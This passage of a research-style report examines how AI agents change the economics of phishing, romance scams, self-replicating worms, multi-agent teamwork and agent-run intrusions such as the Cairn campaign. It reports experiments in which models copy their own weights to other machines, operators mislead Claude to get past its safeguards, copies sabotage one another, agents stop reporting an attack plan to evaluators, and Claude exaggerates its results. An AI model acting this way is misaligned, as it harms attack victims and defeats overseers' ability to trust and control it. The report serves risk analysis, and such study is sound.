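The two trials differ too much to compare 54% with 10% directly. Heiding and colleagues used stronger models, knew each person's affiliation and field, and wrote to people who were expecting emails. The German university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people clicked, a rate of 11% per person and 4.5% per email. This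 trial had no human-written messages for comparison, but it shows that when attempts are cheap enough to repeat, the success rate per person can be more than twice the rate per attempt.

Heiding and colleagues assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a rate they take from legitimate online marketing, and that each payment brings in $136. On those assumptions, the expert spends about $215 per paying victim, more than the payment brings in. With the agent, the cost is about $4, or $11 including the minute of human time per message that the model allows for. To recover the estimated $16,120 cost of building the system, the attacker would need to send about 10,000 messages at that conversion rate, or 54,000 if only 0.6% of clicks lead to a payment. The real rate for fraud may be very different, and a shortage of money mules would lower it.

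Filters can change these figures more than the price of tokens can. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97% of 363 phishing emails with no false alarms. If a filter stopped 97% of the messages in the larger trial, a click would cost about $10 instead of 30 cents. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, which would make the filter unusable for most people. The German university's commercial filter had flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it, and they bypassed it for the trial.

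### Winning a stranger's trust

Romance-baiting scams require weeks of conversation, so labour makes up much more of their cost. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from the industry behind Southeast Asia's scam compounds, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and built their trust. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

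All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly for translating, polishing and drafting messages. None described a system that built up a victim's trust without human workers. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. To save money, an agent would therefore have to cost less than feeding and guarding prisoners, which is far cheaper than paying an office worker's wage.

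The researchers also tested whether an agent could do the trust-building. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners whom they believed to be human. One was an agent using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other was a university employee with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (ten people), and the human partner persuaded 18% (four people). Volunteers also reported trusting the agent more and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

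The human partners were not experienced scammers and did the task as part of an ordinary job. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. Ten other people left the study early. The volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the experiment can't show how many strangers would have answered at all. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

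This experiment measured success rates but not costs. If its rates held in practice, an agent could cost up to two and a half times as much per conversation as a human worker without costing more per person persuaded. That would weaken the insiders' argument about cost, and falling token prices weaken it further.

Senior staff would still limit how far a gang could expand, because defrauding more victims would require more of them unless the gang trusted agents with their work. All the insiders described the final stage as work for people, because it requires improvisation and a mistake can waste weeks of preparation. If agents did the work of the other 87% of staff for free and everyone cost the same, labour costs would fall by a factor of 1/0.13, or about 7.7. The real saving would be smaller, since senior staff presumably cost more than prisoners do.

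### How a worm spreads

In all these trials, people decided how many copies to run. A worm, by contrast, is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. The fastest well-measured example is Slammer, which spread across the internet in January 2003. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

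A simple equation describes this kind of growth. If *N* machines are vulnerable, *I* of them are infected and each infected machine initially infects others at a rate *k*, then

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*(1 − *I*/*N*).

At the start *I*/*N* is close to zero, so growth is nearly exponential and the number of infections doubles every ln 2/*k* seconds. For Slammer, *k* was therefore about 0.08 per second. As *I* approaches *N*, more and more attempts reach machines already infected, and growth slows to a stop.

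Suppose that 100,000 machines are vulnerable and one is infected. With Slammer's doubling time, half are infected after about 2 minutes 20 seconds, and 90% less than half a minute later. Without the last factor in the equation, the predicted number of infections would double 70 times in ten minutes and exceed the number of machines that have ever existed. The equation leaves out other limits, such as network capacity, so real outbreaks take longer than it predicts.

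Slammer could spread so quickly because it repeated one simple attack. It used a single flaw in one kind of software, so it couldn't infect machines without that flaw. Agents take far longer on each machine, but they can look for a different way into each one.

### Two experiments with self-copying agents

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that uses an open-weight model to plan its attacks. They tested it in 2026 on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines running Linux, Windows and the software of smaller connected devices. Every machine had at least one known kind of weakness. In each of 15 runs, they started the worm on a single machine and left it alone for seven days.

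On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The copying continued for about five generations on average and seven at most. The worm reached half the network in about five days. Over the full week, a new copy appeared about every eight hours.

Most of the worm's 954 attempts failed. It identified the correct weakness in 785, gained control in 346 and started a working copy in 306, or about one new copy for every three attempts. When it identified the weakness but failed to gain control, the cause was usually a mistake in the attack code. Other copies could make up for these failures by retrying the same machine, just as a phisher can make up for failures by repeating attempts cheaply.

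The number of copies grew almost linearly at first, not exponentially, and then slowed as the difficult machines remained. Adding copies evidently didn't speed up the spread in proportion. A network of 33 machines may be too small for that, since a few copies can take the easy targets before the others can contribute much. The experiment therefore can't show how fast such a worm would spread among thousands of machines.

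*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could break into a machine and install a working copy of its own weights and harness there. The target had one easily exploited weakness and no defences. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that fits on a single data-centre GPU, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse, or 33%. A larger model from the same family succeeded in 19%.

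Anthropic's and OpenAI's models can't copy their own weights, which stay on their providers' computers, so the researchers had them install the larger Qwen model. In runs where the model didn't refuse, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 did so in 33% of these runs. Some models refused often. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rate to 15% for GPT-5.4 and 7% for the larger Qwen model, but leaves Opus 4.6 above 70%.

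In a separate test, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, with targets in the United States, Finland and India. The model copied itself to the first target, and each new copy attacked the next target. The third copy was running after 2 hours 41 minutes, an average of 54 minutes per copy, and nobody had intervened. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

This chain shows that repeated copying is possible, but not that it is reliable. If every step had the 33% success rate from the first test, about one chain in 27 would complete all three steps. For the larger Qwen model, success fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The researchers also told each copy where to find its target, and every target had the expensive GPU that a copy needs.

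Each copy in the chain made only one more, so the growth was not exponential either. If every copy instead kept making a new one every 54 minutes, the total would double each time and reach 100,000 in about 15 hours. If only one attempt in three succeeded and failures took as long as successes, it would take about two days. Both estimates assume an unlimited supply of easy targets with suitable hardware, which does not exist.

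| | Slammer | Guan and colleagues | Air and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it spread | The internet | 33 virtual machines in a laboratory | Four rented machines on three continents |
| Way in | The same flaw every time | Chosen for each machine | Chosen for each machine |
| Speed | Doubled every 8.5 seconds at first | One new copy about every 8 hours | One new copy about every 54 minutes |
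| Reach | Most vulnerable machines in ten minutes | 62% of the network in seven days | All three targets in 2 hours 41 minutes |

Even at the speed of the chain, an agent takes several hundred times as long to produce a copy as Slammer took to double. But it can attack machines with very different weaknesses, so repairing one flaw no longer stops the outbreak. Guan and colleagues also gave their worm access to public information about flaws that became known after its model's training. Three machines had such flaws, and the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on them. Such a worm could therefore start using a newly announced flaw before most owners have installed the repair.

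### Whether another infection is free

Guan and colleagues claim that their worm's marginal cost per infection is zero because it runs on stolen computing power. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it can install its model there and use it to direct copies on weaker machines. If this worked on a large scale, an attacker could double the number of victims at no extra cost. Attacks tailored to each machine would then be scalable in Herley's sense, which they aren't when the attacker has to pay for tokens.

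The main runs did not directly test whether the worm could steal computing power, because the researchers supplied all the copies from the laboratory's own pool of GPUs so that they could run several experiments at once. In a separate test of such theft, the worm set up its model on a new machine in 22 of 32 attempts. The main runs may have been faster than a real outbreak, in which many copies might have to wait for a single stolen GPU.

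The supply is also limited, even at a price of zero. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU, and every copy on a weaker machine adds to the load on the few that do the reasoning. Additional infections therefore slow the attacker down and raise the risk that the owner of a busy GPU notices.

Stealing computing power might not save the attacker much money. Czybik and colleagues estimate that a GPU rents for $2 an hour, though the worm needs a larger model than theirs. At that price, five GPUs would cost $1,680 for a week, or about $82 for each machine the worm reached. That is too much to pay for access to an ordinary home computer but very little for access to a company. The attacker gains more from not depending on any provider. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that older worms already spread at almost no cost per machine. Their worm combines this low cost with a separate plan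 for each target.

### What a defended network would change

Neither experiment included anyone trying to stop the agents. Guan and colleagues installed no security software on their machines, and every machine could connect to every other. Real networks contain many machines with no usable weakness, and owners often divide their networks into sections. These obstacles hinder a slow worm more than a fast one, because an agent might spend hours on a machine it cannot infect, while Slammer lost only a fraction of a second.

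Suppose that a share *d* of machines is vulnerable, an attempt on a vulnerable machine succeeds with probability *p* and takes *t* hours, and defenders find and remove a copy after *L* hours. If attempts on other machines take just as long, each copy produces on average

*R* = *dpL*/*t*

new copies before defenders remove it. The worm spreads only if *R* is greater than 1. Take *p* as one-third, roughly the rate in Guan and colleagues' experiment, and suppose that attempts take an hour and copies survive for a day. If every machine is vulnerable, *R* is 8. If one machine in eight is vulnerable, *R* is 1, and if only one in 50 is, *R* is 0.16 and the outbreak soon ends.

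An agent that recognises unpromising machines quickly would do better than this. Better models would raise *p* and faster chips would reduce *t*. Guan and colleagues expect both changes and warn that defenders will have less time to respond. Their worm was easy to detect because they deliberately gave it no means of hiding. A criminal would try to hide the worm, which would increase *L*.

The 15 runs all used the same set of machines and weaknesses, so their average is a fairly good estimate for that network but little guide to how much the result would vary between companies. Defenders would have to do more than remove copies one by one, because Guan and colleagues designed the worm so that surviving copies could take over the work of removed ones and break into cleaned machines again. A cleaned machine would remain a target until its weakness was repaired.

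## Experiments on groups of agents working together

The computer scientist Frederick Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take up the time of the colleagues who train them, and everyone has more people to keep informed. Copies of an agent need no training, but they still have to divide the work, share what they find and avoid undoing each other's changes. A thousand copies can do a thousand times the work of one only if the task requires very little coordination.

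### What it costs to keep a team informed

When everyone in a team must talk to everyone else, ten members have 45 links to maintain and a hundred have 4,950. In a hierarchy, where everyone except the leader reports to one manager, a hundred members need only 99 links. A shared notice board needs a hundred, one for each member, but the members still have to read what the others post. If each member posts one message and reads all the rest, they read 9,900 messages in total.

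*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) lists this growing burden of reading as one of three reasons groups of agents scale poorly. The others are that shared work of unknown quality makes useful information hard to find, and that groups cope badly when an agent fails. Earlier notice-board designs solved only the last problem. The paper's own system, which also uses a shared medium, kept improving as the number of agents rose to 128 and tolerated losing some of them midway.

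*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) measured communication overhead in teams of up to nine copies of one model. A "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, and all of them use message boards and shared files. Suppose each link between two agents takes up a fraction *c* of each one's time. In a team of *n* agents, communication then takes a share *c*(*n* − 1) of the team's time if everyone talks to everyone. In a hierarchy, the share is 2*c*(*n* − 1)/*n*, which stays below 2*c* at any team size.

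The measured share of time spent on communication rose from 12% in a team of two to 30% in a team of nine. With *c* at 12%, a team of nine would spend 96% of its time on communication if everyone talked to everyone, and 21% in a hierarchy. The agents had evidently organised themselves more like a hierarchy. They also had to wait for each other, since an agent saw a message only after finishing its current step, and testers couldn't start until they had something to test.

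Output grew more slowly than the team. On long tasks, eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much code as one. The figure was about 3.9 on open-ended tasks and 1.9 on tasks with a single answer or a fixed specification. The team grew only 4.5-fold if the CEO is counted, so the loss is smaller than the eightfold increase in specialists suggests. Lines of code are also a crude measure of useful work.

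The main benefit of a team was speed. The researchers calculated that teams reached about the same average score as a single agent with the same number of tokens in roughly a third of the time. But the models had to be trained to work in the harness, which lowered the scores of two models without that training on 12 of 16 benchmarks each. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that develop applications, token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight, and larger teams used more tokens both per agent and in total.

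### Repeated attempts

Copies that work separately avoid these costs. If each attempt on a target has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If *p* is 5%, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 92%. At $4 per attempt, as in the earlier illustration, the 50 attempts cost $200. An attacker who doesn't care which target is hit can do better by trying 50 different targets once each, which yields 2.5 successes on average.

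The average success rate is a poor guide to what repetition can achieve, because repetition achieves much less if some targets are beyond the model's ability. Suppose 60% of targets are impossible for the model and it has a 12.5% chance per attempt on each of the others. The average is still 5% per attempt, but 50 attempts on every target would succeed against just under 40% of them, and no number of copies could raise that above 40%.

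*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to find such limits in advance. The effect is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pull a rope less hard in a group than alone. The method uses a small pilot run to estimate how many of *N* agents contribute independent evidence. If an exponent β is close to zero, adding agents eventually stops helping, while a positive β means further agents still add something.

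Copies of one model often make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a group to create something impressive, more than half of the agents built either a compiler or a program that simulates light, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In one run, agents that had to share a limited computer system sent it 2.4 million requests, and it accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different contexts and will not all run the same model. An attacker could also vary them deliberately.

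Agents that reason similarly may sometimes work better as a team. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) tested agents that had to settle conflicts over goals without negotiating. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed on more than 90% of conflicts in the first round, but with the two Llama models, teams did worse than a simple rule that used no language model.

Anthropic also compared separate and joint work in a search for software flaws. Agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. A team of 45 agents, which shared a forum and could search anywhere in 15 projects, found 266 using 27 million. Within the same code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Overall, the team used about a third as many tokens per flaw, but about half of the flaws it found were outside the code that the separate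 agents had searched.

Claude Mythos Preview produced both sets of results. Only 12 flaws appeared in both, so someone who wanted to find as many as possible would use both methods. A team that had the same forum but ran the weaker Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and the system joined their answers. In a centralised team, one agent assigned and checked the work. Members of a decentralised team debated with each other, and a hybrid team had both a coordinator and direct messages between members.

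| Arrangement | Average success rate | Reasoning turns per task | Spread of errors (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

These averages combine very different results across tasks. On financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read regulatory news while others studied company filings and operations. Agents working independently still gained 57%, so most of the benefit did not require the agents to communicate.

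On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, but neither step was necessary, and only the third agent did useful work. Teams also did slightly worse than single agents at repairing software.

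The last column of the table estimates how much extra work errors caused as they passed through a team. It doesn't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers, since they failed 63% of the time, compared with 53% for single agents. A coordinator that checked the work limited the spread of errors, but checking took many more turns.

The experiment may understate how useful teams are to an attacker, for two reasons. First, Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total number of tokens as a single agent, an average of about 4,800 per trial, so adding members left fewer for each one. An attacker who adds copies can also buy more tokens. Second, the independent arrangement combined good and bad answers without choosing between them, whereas an attacker who makes 50 separate attempts can use one that succeeds and ignore the rest.

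Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended not to help once a single agent succeeded at more than about 45% of tasks. Newer models have not clearly changed this. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams with single agents, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites similar work by Xu and colleagues, who found that single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at much lower cost.

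### Whether better models fix bad teamwork

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied how teams of agents fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in system design, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of results. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the groups' shares as 42%, 37% and 21%, but describes a smaller sample of 200 or more records, so the percentages may come from an earlier version of the study.

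Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not prevent all these failures, because even capable members fail in a badly designed organisation. Anthropic's experiments only partly support this. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups were instructed to form their own teams, some had set roles, and others took orders from a CEO. The choice of model had a large effect on the results, but these instructions had little.

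Eighty agents running Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the game's code, and 80 running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few of these changes were accepted, often because they conflicted. Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents edited shared files and still had a high acceptance rate. None of the teams produced a good game.

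Dividing information among agents can also lead a team to the wrong answer. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and each decisive fact was known to only one member. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17% to 36%. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports that teams of identical models averaged 6.2% on the hard setting of its open-ended test.

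### The largest teams

Much larger teams have since succeeded at mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so they sent fewer than one message for every 18 pairs. They also wrote about 48,000 tokens for each message, which suggests they did most of their work alone. OpenAI's researchers still did some of the managing. They gave groups different versions of the problem, moved agents from other problems and used the company's Codex software to pass useful ideas between groups.

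Kim and colleagues had expected that, on a fixed budget, communication in teams of more than three or four agents would leave each agent too little room to reason. OpenAI avoided that limit by spending far more. Its executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Zarov and colleagues point out that nobody ran a single agent on the problem for comparison, so the result shows that 10,000 agents can work together but not how many were needed for the proof.

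Zarov and colleagues report that Anthropic tested teams of 1 to 100 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks, and that scores rose with diminishing returns as teams grew. On mathematical proofs, a team of 100 with only messaging tools formed its own hierarchy, in which about a dozen agents led the others. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that used general tools and a shared database to reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents had completed the first such proof two months earlier.

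Computer-checked proofs suit large teams unusually well because they divide into many smaller statements, and a computer can check each one before anyone builds on it. The agents had no comparable way to check whether their fantasy game was fun.

### Conflict and silence within a team

Copies of one model can work against each other if they receive different instructions, whereas the members of Bostrom's "copy clan" would avoid the quarrels of human groups because they all share a goal. Anthropic told three copies to each rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the copies soon treated the others as deliberate opponents and sabotaged their work, for example by disabling their accounts. In 98% of runs with Mythos 5, the copies eventually agreed to a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never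 settled. An attacker who gives inconsistent orders to a large team of agents could therefore lose much of the team's work.

Unlike adding people to a group, adding agents may not increase the risk that a member informs on it. Zarov and colleagues tested this in scenarios based on the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face. In one scenario, other agents pressed the team to join a cyberattack. None of the tested agents took part at any stage of training. Early in training, at least one agent reported the plan to the human evaluators in 77% of runs, but by the end of training, none did. The training had not rewarded reporting, which may explain the decline, though the experiments did not isolate the cause.

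Agents that refuse to take part would hinder an attacker more than agents that report the attack. Someone with an open-weight model might remove the refusals by further training, and these results suggest that the remaining copies would not necessarily warn anyone.

### Coordinated personas in politics

An influence campaign can use agents to play many different people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns that groups of malicious agents could imitate human social behaviour and adapt as they work. The danger to democracy is that people may mistake the apparent agreement of many strangers for real public opinion. The paper is a forecast and says the effect is not predetermined. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) considers the risks for democracy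 and development in Africa.

Studies so far have measured what agents can do more than what effect they have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. The test involved no real voters. In Gressel and colleagues' experiment, an agent won the trust of human volunteers, but it worked alone and the volunteers had agreed to talk to it.

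The cost of such a campaign is easier to estimate than its effect. A thousand personas each writing 100,000 tokens a day would produce 3 billion tokens in a 30-day month. With Kimi K2.6, that would cost about $36,000 at Epoch AI's figure of $12 per million output tokens, which appears to include the cost of the text the model reads, so personas that read little would cost less. The Internet Research Agency had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million in 2016, although that covered much more than writing posts. A modern campaign would also need accounts that platforms do not close and, like the agency, people who are open to persuasion.

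Similarities between copies could expose a campaign. When Anthropic asked agents to write fiction on any subject, several in different runs gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". The organiser could give each persona a different history and style, but would then have to keep each persona consistent over months.

### Which harms can use many copies

*Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) distinguishes tasks by how much their parts affect each other. One agent can water a garden while another goes shopping without coordinating, but robots that share a floor must take account of each other's routes. On a large routing task of this second kind, a team of six agents searched about twice as fast as one. Amdahl's law gives the same speedup for six workers if 60% of the work can run in parallel. In that case, adding more workers could never make the team more than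 2.5 times as fast as one worker.

The same distinction applies to harmful work:

| Activity | How much the parts depend on each other | What more copies are likely to add |
|---|---|---|
| Sending fraudulent messages to many people | Hardly at all | More victims, until filters stop the messages or money mules run out |
| Searching many programs for flaws | Slightly, because agents may duplicate work | More flaws, up to the limit of the model's ability |
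| Running many political personas | Moderately, because they must seem separate and stay consistent | More posts and conversations, with an unknown effect on opinion |
| Breaking into one well-defended network | Strongly, because later steps rely on earlier ones | A quicker search for a way in, but less help afterwards |
| Seizing and holding buildings | Strongly, and in a physical place | Help with planning, but nobody to hold the buildings |

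More copies can also make an intrusion riskier for the attacker, because a mistake by one copy inside a company's network can alert the defenders to all the others. When a fraudulent message fails, the sender usually loses only one potential victim.

Attacking many separate targets at the same moment can require very little communication, though it may look like the work of a closely coordinated team. The harness only has to give every copy the same starting time, whereas a human group would have to trust each member to keep the plan secret until then. Attacks are much harder when every part must succeed. If a plan has ten essential parts, each with an independent 90% chance of working, the whole plan succeeds only about 35% of the time. Extra copies help if they can retry a failed part before anyone notices, but not if the first failure alerts the defenders.

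## Reports of attacks carried out with AI agents

In most of the experiments, researchers set the targets and nobody tried to stop the agents, whereas real attackers pick their own targets, some of which are well defended. Information about real attacks comes mainly from AI providers, which see their own customers' requests, and from security companies that find servers the attackers forgot to protect. One such find, in October 2026, included failed attempts as well as successful ones, so we can roughly estimate what a break-in costs.

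### The Cairn campaign

Cairn is an open-source harness that runs several agents on one problem. The user gives it a starting point and a goal, and can add hints. Each agent posts what it discovers on a shared notice board for the others to use. Its developer wrote on X that Cairn was not designed for hacking, but criminals have adopted it, and some of them left their control panels open to anyone who found the address.

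*Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes more than 20 open panels that criminals probably controlled. Snorre Fagerland, who works for the security company NorForge, began searching after another company, Gambit Security, found Cairn on a criminal's server. One set of 14 panels, with instructions in Chinese, held more than 1,100 attack projects. Whoever ran these panels apparently wanted to gain lasting access to online shops and payment systems and make money from it later.

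Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) attributes the campaign to a single Chinese-speaking hacker, who did almost none of the work. According to Claims Journal's reprint, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), the campaign began on 25 September with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Within about three weeks, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and had succeeded at more than 100 companies. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the whole campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, apparently from both DeepSeek's models and Claude.

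That works out at about $4 per attempt and, with about 8% of attempts succeeding, about $50 per breach. The campaign therefore covers the cost of its tokens if an average breach is worth more than $50.

If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the agents worked for about 27,600 hours in three weeks, with an average of about 55 attempts under way at once. Matching those hours would take 230 people working 40-hour weeks, far more than the 87 employees on the Conti gang's list. The comparison is loose, because a skilled person might need less than 23 hours for some sites and would give up on many others sooner.

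Persistence seems to have been one of the agents' strengths. In one attack, they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they looked for other systems connected with the company and got into one after hours of trial and error. Fagerland, who has worked in computer security for nearly three decades, was impressed. Few criminals would pay a person to spend that long on a target that might yield nothing.

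The operator had also automated much of the choice of targets. A typical task listed online shops with a certain amount of traffic, and a program had already confirmed that each shop accepted orders. For a thief who wants payment data, a working checkout page is the kind of visible sign of value that Herley described, and a program can easily check for it.

### What $50 per breach leaves out

The $50 figure is an uncertain estimate. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) explains that NorForge never saw how many tokens the agents used. NorForge estimated a cost of about $5 per project, including failures, and a success rate of about 10%, which also comes to $50 per success.

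The prices given earlier suggest that the true figure may be higher. A copy of Kimi K2.6 that writes continuously for 23 hours costs about $35. The Cairn agents may have used a cheaper model or spent most of the time waiting for websites to respond, and most of the failed attempts may have ended early. But if every attempt cost $35, a breach would cost about $420. That is still a small sum for access to a company's website, and an operator with stolen keys would have paid nothing.

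The estimate covers only tokens. Someone also had to rent servers, set up 14 panels and build the program that supplied the targets. If the operator worked full time for the three weeks and valued that time at $60 an hour, the average wage of an American penetration tester, labour would add $7,200, more than the agents cost, and raise the cost per breach to about $122. But most of that work would not need repeating for the next thousand sites, so the cost per breach would fall as the campaign grew.

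The number of successes is also uncertain. Cairn records whether its agents have reached their goal, and Radar Digital notes that groups of attackers defined success differently. NorForge checked some of the breaches directly, and several companies confirmed that something had happened. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said that the hacker had reached a separate site with only product support information. Deere said it had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed", and the engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site run by a supplier. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged a breach, and the other victims did not reply. If only half of the recorded successes were real, the cost per success would be twice as high.

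Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, and nobody has reported how much money the campaign made. The panels contained hundreds of passwords, keys and other secrets, but an automated checker classified only 11% of them as valid. A break-in is only a step towards theft, as stealing passwords was for the thieves who lacked money mules. The campaign is therefore strong evidence that agents make attempts cheap, but not of how much harm followed.

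One attacker Fagerland observed through an open panel stole credit card data, and another tried to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. According to Claims Journal, Gambit Security documented a separate campaign in September, in which agents helped breach 25 companies and the attackers stole at least 600,000 card records.

The open panels also put the victims at further risk, because anyone who found one could read the secrets it held. By using agents instead of accomplices, the operator avoided the risk of informers, but left the agents' detailed records unprotected.

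### The earlier espionage case and the work left for people

A year before the Cairn campaign, agents carried out most of at least one large operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and their harness split each attack into smaller jobs for several copies of Claude.

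Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In a shorter account, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

By the bottleneck formula, free labour for 80–90% of a job cuts its cost by a factor of 5 to 10, so a group with a fixed number of people could take on five to ten times as many targets. This probably understates the effect. The formula is based on the share of the work people would have done without agents that agents have taken over, but Anthropic's percentages describe how people and agents divided the work in this operation. If people would have needed weeks for what Claude did in hours, the agents took over more than 80–90% of the original work.

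The report also gives times for two stages, and these suggest a larger factor:

| Stage | Claude's work | Human review | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 3–4% |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 4–5% |

The last column is based on the assumption that the shortest reviews went with the shortest runs and the longest with the longest. If so, one person reviewing full-time could keep about 20 to 30 copies busy. That is enough for a campaign against 30 organisations, but not 1,200. If each site in the Cairn campaign had needed five decisions, the operator would have had to make 6,000 in three weeks, or nearly 300 a day.

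The Cairn operator avoided this limit by leaving those decisions to the agents. People still had to write the instructions and build the system, but that work doesn't grow with the number of sites. Making money from the breaches would presumably still take time for each victim, and the operator seems to have put it off.

The earlier group sought intelligence from governments and large companies, while the later operator targeted shops that a program had picked, so the rise from 30 targets to 1,200 in a year does not show that agents became forty times as effective. Anthropic also found that Claude often exaggerated its results in 2025. It reported that passwords worked when they did not and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it reported. Stronger models may have reduced the problem, but the Cairn records cannot show by how much, because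 only some of the breaches have been independently confirmed.

Security specialists doubted Anthropic's 2025 report at the time, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. The report attributes the operation to the Chinese state without giving its evidence, names no victims and omits the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same attackers. The Cairn case is easier to believe in this respect, because Reuters checked the records and asked the victims.

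### Student operators and a theft from shared software

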